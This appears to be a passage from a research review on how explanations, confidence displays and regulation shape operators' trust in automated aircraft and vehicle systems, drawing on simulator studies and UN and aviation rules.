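The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published a joint position on 12 December 2025. IFALPA (2025) summarizes it as requiring AI to support pilots and not replace them. Much of the full paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, fits the view that trust should rest on testing. It demands that regulators certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system. It criticizes efforts to promote trust as a "branding exercise" and says trust should result from certification, understanding and training.

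But the associations put transparency first in their list of what should produce trust. They want AI to present options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how it selected those options and how confident it is in each. The pilot would choose among them, start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. The associations do not accept certification as a substitute for explanations, because they think an AI that nobody can explain should not be certified.

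Their demand for options is close to Miller's evaluative AI, and they support it with an argument about liability. The associations warn that if a pilot and an AI share a decision, it may be unclear who is responsible, and people may act to avoid blame instead of choosing the best outcome. For example, one pilot interviewed by Zhang and colleagues thought that a screenshot from a certified aid could help him in court.

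Auto-GCAS would fit these principles badly, since it offers no options and acts without the pilot's agreement. The associations don't have to defend or reject it, because it is a military system and they are concerned with civil aviation and AI. But a rule against fixed outcomes can't apply everywhere, because when 1.5 seconds are left and the pilot may be unconscious, someone must have made the decision in advance.

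### Rules for cars

The United Nations rules for automated vehicles are based mostly on testing and approval. *UN Regulation No 171*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, took effect on 22 September 2024 and covers level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. Manufacturers must document the design and its limits for an approval authority, which relies on audits and on tests on tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must then monitor how the system performs in service.

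Drivers get educational material, along with messages and signals from the car. The regulation distinguishes between a system that is actively assisting and one that is switched on but standing by. A driver can easily miss this difference, but a status display can make it clear. The regulation's introduction requires enough information for the driver to supervise the assistance, but does not mention a reason for each manoeuvre.

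The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out of additional driver assistance systems* reports that under the original rules drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, and that alarms start if the driver looks away from the road for five seconds. If the driver ignores the warnings, the car stops.

The regulation's introduction gives a good argument against relying on experience. The better a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it, until they may even mistake it for full automation. Good experience with a level 2 system can therefore cause overreliance, and accident investigators have examined several crashes involving such overreliance. Monitoring can detect that drivers have looked away, but UNECE concedes that current technology cannot directly detect when they are looking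 at the road but thinking about something else.

Drivers also lack much of the training that makes this approach work in aviation. F-16 pilots take a course that includes Auto-GCAS. Drivers receive educational material, but UNECE admits it cannot guarantee that they read or understand it.

Regulators are nevertheless allowing these systems to do more. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a draft set of amendments would let cars start more manoeuvres themselves away from highways and when the driver need not hold the wheel. It would also strengthen driver monitoring and require manufacturers to report serious incidents. At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that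 the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The meeting's chair said safety data from any country would be welcome. If trust should rest on performance, regulators should see that data before they allow the new uses.

The meeting sent the draft forward for a vote in June 2026. Norway had reservations because the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

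A separate regulation covers automated driving itself, from level 3 up. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements on 24 June 2026. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual acceptance.

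The rules are not yet in force under the 1958 agreement. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object.

UN News reports that an automated car will have to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its manufacturer will have to show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must set out a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system can do the whole driving task safely, and keep monitoring the system after sale. The car must also record safety data. These requirements give approval authorities and investigators plenty of evidence and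 reasoning to examine, much as EASA's guidance does for aircraft, but passengers benefit only indirectly.

Monitoring continues at these levels. A late correction to the text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, refers to whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. This presumably matters most in cars that can hand control back to a person.

### When failures are rare

People learn quickly from failures that happen often. A controller may see several false alerts in a shift, but a pilot in Zhang and colleagues' interviews had made only four or five diversions in twelve years. If an aid gives bad advice in 20 cases out of 100, as in the earlier example, the chance of getting good advice on five diversions in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About a third of captains could therefore fly for twelve years without seeing an error, and might reasonably conclude that the aid is excellent. If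 the aid were wrong in only five cases out of 100, about 77% would see no error.

A whole fleet's experience may not be enough either. Showing with 95% confidence that a system works at least 98% of the time would require 149 successes in a row. Auto-GCAS has about a dozen confirmed saves, and a list of saves leaves out any crash the system failed to prevent. So the 98% estimate has to rest on testing and analysis of past accidents.

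This is a good reason to let engineers and regulators do most of the evaluation, but their tests cover only the situations they think of, and a system that passes may still lack a vital fact, as NASA's landing planner did. Average reliability is nearly all that matters for Auto-GCAS because nobody expects the pilot to judge each pull-up, whereas the captain has to judge each of the planner's recommendations.

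People may also learn too little from the failures they do see. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports two driving-simulator experiments in which trust grew during the first interactions with an automated car, fell after a malfunction, and then recovered as the drive went on. The recovery is reasonable if the malfunction was a rare event, but a mistake if the same conditions would cause it again. A driver can't learn which is true from a smooth drive in other conditions.

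### When the software changes

Experience with one version of a system may not apply to the next. Suppose a driver has learned that his car brakes needlessly for the shadow of a certain bridge. An update fixes this but makes the car slower to react to motorcycles. If he relies on his experience with the old version, he will be too cautious at the bridge and too confident around motorcycles.

Direct evidence on how updates affect trust is scarce, but a simple calculation suggests how they could limit what a driver learns from experience. A driver who uses the system on 300 trips without a failure can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such trips. If the manufacturer updates the software monthly and he makes 20 trips a month, he can only rule out failure rates above about 14% for any one version. Most of what he learned will usually carry over to the next version, but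 he has no way of knowing which parts.

Updates can also improve trust. In the third year of the F-16 research, pilots still complained about one kind of needless activation, but they understood the problem and knew that a fix was coming. Auto-GCAS was easy to relearn because a pilot could describe the rule in a sentence and see it at work in the chevrons. A neural network, by contrast, may change in ways that even its engineers can find only by retesting it.

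Retesting is difficult if a car reacts slightly differently each time, because passing a test once proves less than it would for a conventional system. An April 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 171 included clarifications on the repeatability of tests for algorithms that do not follow fixed rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Regulators have dealt with software updates mainly by tracking them. In aircraft, EASA's proposed ban on learning in service serves this purpose. For cars, Regulation 171 provides for an identification number for software that affects approval, and the draft amendments would require compliance with the separate UN rules on software updates. These measures help an authority establish which version a car was running.

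An airline can brief its crews or retrain them in a simulator before they fly with new software, but a car may update overnight in the garage and leave the driver unaware of what he has to relearn. A short note that the car now reacts later to motorcycles would tell him which part of his experience no longer applies, and he could read it before setting off.

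## Do explanations help operators tell right advice from wrong?

A driver who reads that his car now reacts later to motorcycles should become more careful behind motorcycles and stay as relaxed as before on an empty road. If the notice makes him nervous everywhere, he relies on the car less but is no better at judging when to rely on it. His judgment also doesn't improve if he relies on the car more because the manufacturer's candor convinces him that everything is under control.

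An experiment can show whether explanations help operators tell right advice from wrong only if the system sometimes gives wrong advice. In NASA's 2016 planner experiment, the recommended landing was always the best one, so accepting more recommendations could only look like an improvement.

### Sensitivity

Benk and Miller's criterion measures how readily a person says yes. Signal detection theory also has a measure of how well the person tells the two kinds of case apart, called *sensitivity* and written d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each piece of advice leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary along one bell curve for right advice and another for wrong advice, and the operator accepts whatever falls above a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

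d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing.

Suppose operators accept 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. Designers try two explanations, A and B. The last three rows are based on a hypothetical 100 recommendations from the aid, 80 of which are right.

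| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.88 |
| Recommendations accepted | 64 | 80 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Explanation A makes operators more willing to accept advice but does not change their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Explanation B more than doubles that sensitivity. The two explanations would look identical if the aid were always right.

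Explanation A would also do well on cruder measures. Operators who see it accept exactly 80% of the advice, which matches the aid's reliability, and they misjudge 24 recommendations instead of 32. Its value depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Operators reject 12 fewer right recommendations but accept four more wrong ones, so the explanation does net harm if following wrong advice is more than three times as harmful as rejecting right advice. A captain who rejects a good airport usually goes to another adequate one, but if she follows a bad recommendation, she could end up at a runway where she can't land.

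Measuring sensitivity takes a fair number of failures. A driver whose car fails once gives researchers only one yes-or-no result, and each pilot in the 32-pilot diversion study met only one scenario that exposed bad advice. But if a simulated system fails every few minutes, people learn to expect failures, which they wouldn't in a real car. Most driving researchers have settled for less direct evidence, such as how close drivers came to a crash when the automation failed.

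### Showing a car's uncertainty

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) builds on two driving-simulator studies from 2013. In one, *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin and colleagues put seven bars in the instrument cluster to show how uncertain the car's ability to drive itself was. Drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than drivers without them, yet they took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less.

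Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a simpler signal in the other study, *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*. It was a schematic face that looked uncertain when the situation was unclear. Every participant drove with both high- and low-reliability automation while busy with other tasks, but only some had the symbol. Those who did had more time left before a collision when the automation failed. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and to understand better that the system was fallible. They trusted the automation more than the drivers without the symbol did.

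Showing uncertainty lowered trust in one experiment and raised it in the other, but it helped drivers take over in both. Trust may have differed because the seven bars constantly reminded drivers of the car's uncertainty, while the face appeared only now and then, so drivers felt reassured when it was absent. This is a guess, and the studies differed in other ways. Average trust is the wrong measure anyway. Helldin and colleagues' drivers trusted the car less but took their eyes off the road for longer, presumably because they had a better idea of when they could safely do so.

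Kunze and colleagues measured trust several times during a 20-minute drive on a simulated British motorway. The 34 participants searched for targets on a tablet while a level 3 car drove. Fog varied the visibility between about 90 metres and a kilometre. Fog scatters lidar pulses, so it was a believable reason for the car's uncertainty. One group had a display of a beating heart, whose rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog.

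All the drivers could see the fog through the windscreen, but only those with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened and looked at the road more often. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had better resolution. The drivers without the display apparently noticed the fog but did not connect it with what the car could do.

Near the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car approached a stationary vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have crashed. Drivers with the display swerved less sharply, and their minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for those without it. They did not start to respond significantly sooner, so the benefit probably came from already knowing what was around them. They had also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation midway.

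The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air, and shortly before the takeover request they were spending 12% of their time looking at the heart. Some of the improvement may therefore come from watching the car more closely throughout the drive. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that drivers can read with their peripheral vision. The displayed heart was also accurate by design, since the car's only failure came when the heart was beating fastest. A driver whose car failed in clear air, with the heart beating slowly at 50 beats per minute, might have done worse than one with no display.

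Better-adjusted trust does not always make driving safer. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen used augmented reality to show drivers what the car's sensors could detect. Drivers adjusted their trust better and liked the displays, but the displays had no major safety benefits.

### How trust falls and recovers

Two simulator studies by Kraus and colleagues, published in 2019, tracked trust through takeover requests and malfunctions. Participants rode in a level 3 car on a motorway, playing a game on a tablet, and filled in a short questionnaire after each overtaking manoeuvre. The malfunction was mild, with the car giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road by itself.

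The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. "Later" means at the next measurement after the car had resumed driving.

| | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request, all 31 drivers in study 1 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, study 1 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction without advance information, study 2 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction with advance information, study 2 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

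The falls in trust were modest and brief. By the end of the automated drive, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not. But a second takeover request, late in study 1, lowered trust again, and it had not recovered when the study ended one automated stretch later. Kraus and colleagues leave open whether repeated requests do lasting damage to trust. Lasting damage would be odd in one way, because a car that issues a takeover request at the limit of its abilities is working as designed. A driver who then trusts it less may be confusing a limit that the car detected with one that it failed to detect.

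In study 2, the researchers told two of the four groups that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could give the sensors ambiguous readings and trigger an emergency stop. They described how the car would stop, and each person in these groups went through such a stop in practice. The other two groups heard only that the car had a safe mode. Hearing about the weakness did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive. One informed group and one uninformed group then experienced a malfunction during the drive, and trust hardly changed in the informed group.

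This is encouraging for manufacturers who fear that admitting a weakness will put people off, but the evidence is thin. The fall in trust was statistically significant without the information and not significant with it, but this doesn't show that the two groups, of 11 and 12 people, differed from each other. The informed group had also practised, so we can't tell whether the explanation or the practice kept their trust steady.

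Steady trust is also ambiguous. Ideally, a driver who has been told about white lorries would trust the car as before on an open road and watch it more closely when a white lorry is alongside. Kraus and colleagues asked about trust in the car as a whole and did not record whether drivers behaved differently near lorries, so the improvement they found could mean that drivers became better at judging when to trust the car, or only that they stayed calmer.

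Advance information can also make people slower to respond. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, 90 drivers who had never used a level 2 system received different introductions to one before driving it. Those whose introduction emphasized the system's benefits were more confident in it and more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when it disengaged unexpectedly. Many of the differences between the groups persisted after the drive and some grew, probably because a short drive in which the system mostly works confirms what drivers already believed.

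### Faulty explanations of correct driving

In all these experiments, people received either accurate information about an unreliable car or no information. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) instead gave people unreliable explanations of a car that drove correctly.

The 232 participants, mostly young and many of them students, watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds from inside the car. The scenes included a pedestrian stepping into the road, a driver running a red light and a construction zone at night. Participants heard an explanation of each action as it happened and saw it on the dashboard. Everyone saw each scene three times, with the same driving but a different explanation. In one version the explanation was correct, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another it gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian.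 In the remaining version it also gave the wrong action, such as merging right when the car was slowing down.

| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

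People disliked wrong explanations and, more surprisingly, also thought worse of the driving, even though it had not changed. Confidence fell by about another half point when the announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the explanations and the driving rely on the same reading of the scene. Suppose they do, and the car misreads one scene in 100. The explanations might then be wrong in 80% of the misread scenes and 2% of the others. A wrong explanation would raise the chance that the car has misread the scene from 1% to about 29%, and the passenger would be right to worry. If separate software writes the explanations and gets 5% of them wrong however well the car is reading the road, a wrong explanation leaves that chance at 1%.

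Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study had some evidence for the second possibility. Two-thirds of the videos they watched had a faulty explanation, and in nearly all of them the car drove properly, but participants still rated the driving lower. Seeing the same scene three times with different messages probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on an ordinary journey. Participants were also rating videos, so they could not take control of the car.

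The car never drove badly in the scenes that Kaufman and colleagues analysed, so their experiment provides only half of the data needed to calculate d′. They found that faulty explanations make people reject good driving, but they couldn't test whether people would use a faulty explanation to catch bad driving, which is when a drop in confidence would be useful.

### Where pilots should look

A fighter pilot whose aircraft flies itself has a similar problem to the driver with the tablet. He has other work to do, but he must look up often enough to notice if the software does something dangerous. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) studied this in live flight, which is rare in this field. Pilots went through real combat manoeuvres under the simulated control of autonomous agents. They did other combat tasks at the same time, with and without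 a new system for calibrating their attention, while the researchers tracked their gaze and head position.

With the system, the pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. These results don't establish that the pilots became better at noticing the autonomy's mistakes, because a pilot who watches the software less also has more time for everything else. To test whether they did, the autonomy would have to make occasional mistakes, and the researchers would have to count how often pilots caught them.

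The kind of error the software tends to make would also matter. Suppose two collision warning aids each face 100 encounters, 20 of them dangerous. The first warns of all 20 but also raises 10 false alarms. The second raises no false alarms but misses 10 of the dangerous encounters. Both are right 90% of the time. With the first aid, the operator can relax when it is silent but should check its warnings, since a third are false. With the second, she should act on every warning and keep looking when there is none. A "90% reliable" label would be true of both aids, so she couldn't use it to decide which to do.

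*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), an experiment on simulated drone collision avoidance, examined how people's trust in an aid and dependence on it vary with whether it tends toward false alarms or misses. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the same distinction in automated driving, along with how people hear about a system's reliability, in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*. They write that reliability promotes trust but may also make people worse at monitoring the system. A driver easily notices a false alarm, because he brakes and sees an empty road, but he finds out about a miss only when something nearly hits him. Telling him in advance which error to expect could therefore help him more than months of uneventful driving.

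### Confidence or reasons

The uncertainty displays in cars showed drivers how confident the system was, but not why. A diversion aid could do the same, or it could give its reasons without a confidence figure. A confidence figure lets the captain see at a glance which recommendations to doubt, but doesn't give her any reasoning to check. If the aid gives only reasons, she can check them, but when they all seem equally sensible, she can't tell which recommendations are worth the effort.

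Laboratory experiments with volunteers have not settled whether explanations or confidence figures are better at helping people tell right advice from wrong. Adding explanations to a confidence figure made no significant difference in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, but a language model's explanations did much better than probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment. There is even less evidence from operators. Beller and colleagues and Kunze and colleagues compared an uncertainty display with no display, and neither study gave drivers an explanation, such as a message that fog was interfering with the lidar.

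Neither an explanation nor a confidence score helps much when the system lacks a fact and cannot detect that it is missing, as happened with NASA's planner and the medical emergency. In other cases, it would make sense to show the confidence score with the reason for doubt. "60%: runway report is six hours old" tells the captain that she should check the runway report, and is about as short as a conventional explanation of an airport's advantages. Showing doubts this way would probably make the aid less persuasive, which a manufacturer might not like.

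### When the confidence is wrong

All of this assumes that the aid's confidence figure is related to whether its advice is right. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. It marks 60 as high confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 as low confidence, of which 23 are right. A captain who accepts only the high-confidence recommendations accepts 71% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of about 1.6.

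Suppose the aid inflates its figures, so that even its doubtful recommendations show 92%. If the captain still accepts everything above 90%, she accepts all the wrong advice along with the right. But the better recommendations still have higher figures, so she can correct for the inflation by learning to accept only those above, say, 97%.

Moving the line would not help her if the figures were unrelated to whether the advice is right. Of the 60 recommendations marked high, about 48 would then be right and 12 wrong. If she accepted those 60, she would accept 60% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, a d′ of zero.

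Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016), in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, tested reliable and unreliable warnings of this kind on 34 volunteers in a moving simulator. The notification meant that the car was performing below its best but still well enough to keep going. Sometimes the car then began to drift out of its lane. Fewer drivers responded late when the notifications perfectly matched the need to take over. When the notifications matched poorly and drivers could not see why the car might drift, they were least likely to take over before the drift began, and some responded later. The researchers discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop acting on warnings that have often proved unnecessary.

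The drivers considered the notifications useful and acceptable whether or not they matched the car's competence. A manufacturer that relied on customer satisfaction could therefore release a car with mismatched notifications and not discover the problem.

In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts also varied the accuracy of a car's confidence display, with 20 drivers in a simulator. Drivers made more correct takeover decisions and trusted the car more when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability. The study is small, but it measured decisions as well as opinions, and its results agree with those of the earlier study.

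The closest test for aircraft is *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), by two researchers at CAE, a company that sells simulators and military training. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed a confidence score for each of five possible targets per mission. Under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, and any other target might be a decoy. The scores were accurate in some missions, but many were misleading in others. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

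People followed the recommendations less in the missions with bad scores, so they did notice that something was wrong, but they still identified fewer targets correctly. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.82 in the missions with mostly good scores and 2.37 in the others.

Trust also seemed to depend on how a mission began. If the early scores were accurate, trust stayed high even when later ones were inaccurate, and a bad start kept trust low even after the scores improved. This would be a serious weakness in combat, where a sensor may work until the enemy starts jamming it. But the paper's design table lists the third mission as inaccurate throughout and the fourth as accurate at the start, while its results section swaps the two. The finding needs a clearer replication before designers rely on it for cockpits.

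Participants who doubted a score could open the readings from each uncrewed aircraft and see how the tablet had arrived at it. These readings were the closest thing to stated reasons in the experiment. Scielzo and Lin give no figures on how often people looked at them, or on whether people looked more often when the scores were bad.

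## Is there time to use an explanation, and what should it say?

Scielzo and Lin's participants could look up the readings behind a score, but a driver on a motorway seldom has time for that. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres every second, or about 108 metres during a three-second spoken message. If it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 93 metres to stop, so a driver who waits for the message to end before braking travels farther while listening than while braking.

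At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, three seconds is enough for seven or eight words. The time available varies enormously between the situations in which people want an explanation:

| Situation | Time available | Distance at 130 km/h | Spoken words that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for a sudden obstacle | About 1 second | 36 metres | 2 or 3 |
| Takeover request | 7 seconds | 253 metres | 17 |
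| Diversion to another airport | Several minutes | – | Hundreds |

Kunze and colleagues gave their drivers seven seconds of warning in thick fog. A driver can't spend all of that time listening. If he needs two and a half seconds to look up and take control, and another two to steer around the obstacle, he has two and a half seconds left, enough to hear about six words.

When the car brakes by itself, it slows down whether or not the driver knows why. A message might keep him from pressing the accelerator or prepare him to steer, but it cannot help him brake sooner. The captain with the sick passenger can read a 20-word note about fog in about five seconds, which hardly matters in a decision that takes minutes. But she is also flying the aircraft and talking to the cabin crew, so she may have few of those minutes free, which is one reason to begin support before an emergency.

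### What the car is doing, and why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested how a few words of explanation affect drivers. Sixty-four university students aged 18 to 27 sat in half a Ford Mustang and drove a simulated 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and a highway. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared in the road. The paper calls this semi-autonomous driving, though by SAE International's standard it was level 0.

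One group of 16 heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"). Another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard no message. Koo and colleagues call "Car is braking" the "how" message, but "what" is a clearer name. The alert and the braking came about a second apart.

Drivers who heard only the "what" message, "Car is braking," ran off the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, and those who heard both parts did so least often, 1.06 times. Drivers who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead," did about as well as those who heard no message. The better driving attributed to reasons in the abstract appears only in comparison with hearing "Car is braking" alone.

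Koo and colleagues suggest two reasons why a message about braking affected steering. "Car is braking" may have led drivers to think of the car as in charge, so that they became passive about the parts of driving that were still theirs. It may also have left them wondering why the car was slowing down. Neither reason explains why drivers who heard nothing did better, unless silence left them feeling responsible.

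The result is less secure than its frequent repetition in later papers might suggest. The researchers compared six driving measures: collisions, speeding, running traffic lights, missing stop signs, leaving the road edge, and driving time. Only the road-edge measure differed significantly between the groups. Collisions, which automatic braking exists to prevent, did not. If the six measures were independent and the messages had no effect, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one measure would pass the usual 5% test. The reported statistic for the road edge gives a p-value of about 0.011, above the limit of 0.008 that a standard correction for six measures would set. The gap between the best and worst groups on this measure is large, however, at about 1.3 standard deviations.

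The finding on feelings has more serious problems. Koo and colleagues report that drivers who heard both parts of the message felt worst, with a score of 15.57, and that drivers who heard only the reason felt best, with 11.75. They give a p-value below 0.001 for the interaction between the two parts, but their F statistic of 5.90 gives a p-value of about 0.02. They also write that they reversed the ratings for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" so that a higher score meant better feelings, but that would mean the drivers who heard both parts felt best. And they describe the score as an average of ratings from 1 to 10, but both scores are above 10.

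The description is probably wrong and the scores are unreversed sums, because the rest of the paper consistently treats the combined message as the unpleasant one. A manufacturer would still want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

Koo and colleagues attribute the bad feelings to overload, which is plausible given the length of the message. Its seven words take nearly three seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and the alert and the braking were only a second apart, so the drivers were probably still listening while the car slowed down.

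The researchers recommend the combined message for critical situations and "Obstacle ahead" for others. This gives drivers the longest message when they have the least time. Their experiment doesn't support this division, because every event in it was an emergency. Their suggestion to agree on abbreviations beforehand is more useful. If a driver has learned that a certain tone always means braking, the tone and the word "obstacle" give both parts of the message in under a second.

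### Before the car acts, or afterwards

If a car plans its action early enough, it can tell the driver in advance. *Look who's talking now*, a 2019 simulator study by Du, Haspiel and colleagues, compared explanations given before and after the car acted. Each of the 32 participants took four drives of six to eight minutes in a level 4 car, which never asked them to take over. Each drive included three unexpected events.

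| Drive | When the explanation came | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – |
| Before | 7 seconds before the car acted | "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." |
| After | Within 1 second after it acted | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Veto | Before the car acted, with a request for permission | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. Explanations alone did not raise trust, since average trust across the drives with explanations before or after the action did not differ significantly from trust in the drive without explanations. Participants also preferred the car that explained itself beforehand to the one that explained nothing. Du and colleagues list a preference for early over late explanations among their confirmed predictions, but none of the comparisons they report shows a significant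 difference between the two.

Neither anxiety nor mental workload changed significantly, though average workload was lowest with early explanations (p = 0.09 for the overall difference). Du and colleagues calculated that 32 people were enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so any benefit to workload was probably small. Participants also had very little work to do, because the car drove itself throughout.

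According to Du and colleagues, a 2016 experiment by Koo and colleagues found that an alert before automatic braking made drivers less anxious and more alert. People in that study were driving when the car intervened, and Du and colleagues think this may explain the difference, because drivers feel the car acting against their control, a conflict passengers don't have to worry about.

Letting people refuse the car's plan helped less than the researchers expected. On the trust questionnaire, the car that asked permission scored below the one that gave its reason and then acted. When participants ranked the four drives by trust, however, they placed these two about equal and above the other two. They also judged the car that asked permission to be less intelligent. A veto also takes extra time, because the driver has to listen, look, decide and answer. There is time for that before a change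 of route, but not when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

The same limit applies to all early explanations. A car can explain an action seven seconds ahead only if it can predict the action that early. It may be able to do so when it receives a report of a traffic jam or detects a siren, but it cannot when the truck in front stops abruptly. In the study, that event occurred only on the drive with late explanations. Because the events differed between the four drives, some of the extra trust may have come from less alarming events, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road rather than a truck stopping without warning.

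Du and colleagues also describe a 2018 study in which Körber and colleagues gave drivers an explanation after a takeover request. The explanation did not significantly increase trust, but drivers felt that they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. This fits Endsley's view that explanations mainly improve a person's mental model. The lack of a significant increase in trust does not mean the explanation failed, because a driver who better understands a car's limits may have no reason to trust it more.

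### Information that drivers have to ask for

Another way to save time is to give drivers the essentials and let them ask for the rest. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) compared this with giving them everything at once. Its 30 participants rode in a simulated level 3 car with a small humanoid robot as its voice. On one drive, the robot announced what was happening or what the driver should do, and then gave the reasons. On the other, it left out the reasons, but the driver could say "more information" up to twice at each event.

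Nine of the 30 drivers never asked the robot for information, and only three asked at more than four events. They had little time to ask during a takeover, and some told the researchers that asking could be dangerous. But every driver had first completed a drive in which the robot gave information without being asked, so they already knew roughly what it would add. They might have asked more often in an unfamiliar car.

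Half the participants had a robot whose information was always accurate. For the other half, one of every three pieces of information was wrong. Drivers took control 1.54 seconds after an accurate robot's request and 2.45 seconds after an inaccurate one's (p = 0.037). At 130 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. Taylor and colleagues think that the drivers with inaccurate information were checking it against the road, which would mean that checking delayed them when they had the least time to spare.

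Takeover time did not differ significantly when the robot gave its reasons without being asked (p = 0.91). This is only partly reassuring, because timing started when the robot finished saying "please take over", which leaves out the time the message took up to that point. The paper describes the reasons as coming after the "what" part of the message, and in 1.54 seconds a driver would hear about four words of them. Many drivers had probably taken control before the explanation ended, so the order of the words may matter more than their number.

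Participants could ignore a takeover request, and the simulated car would avoid a crash if they did. When the robot volunteered its reasons, drivers given inaccurate information obeyed about as often as those given accurate information. When drivers had to ask for reasons, those given inaccurate information obeyed less often than those given accurate information (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that volunteered explanations kept drivers from noticing that the robot was unreliable, and they warn of overreliance.

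The evidence for this is weak, because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests in the whole experiment. The printed statistics match what we would see if four of the 15 drivers with inaccurate information refused at least once and none of the other 15 did. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.10.

It is also unclear whether refusing to take over showed better judgement. The robot got details of the situation wrong, but the car was reaching its limits in fog or at roadworks, so drivers who refused were rejecting a sound request because the details given with it were wrong. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when wrong explanations lowered their opinion of good driving.

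### When more information gets in the way

Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research on Chen's three levels of transparency. When time was short, showing the plan, the reasoning and the expected result together raised trust but lowered situation awareness and performance compared with showing only the plan and the expected result. The chevrons in the F-16, whose pilots have 1.5 seconds, also omit the reasoning.

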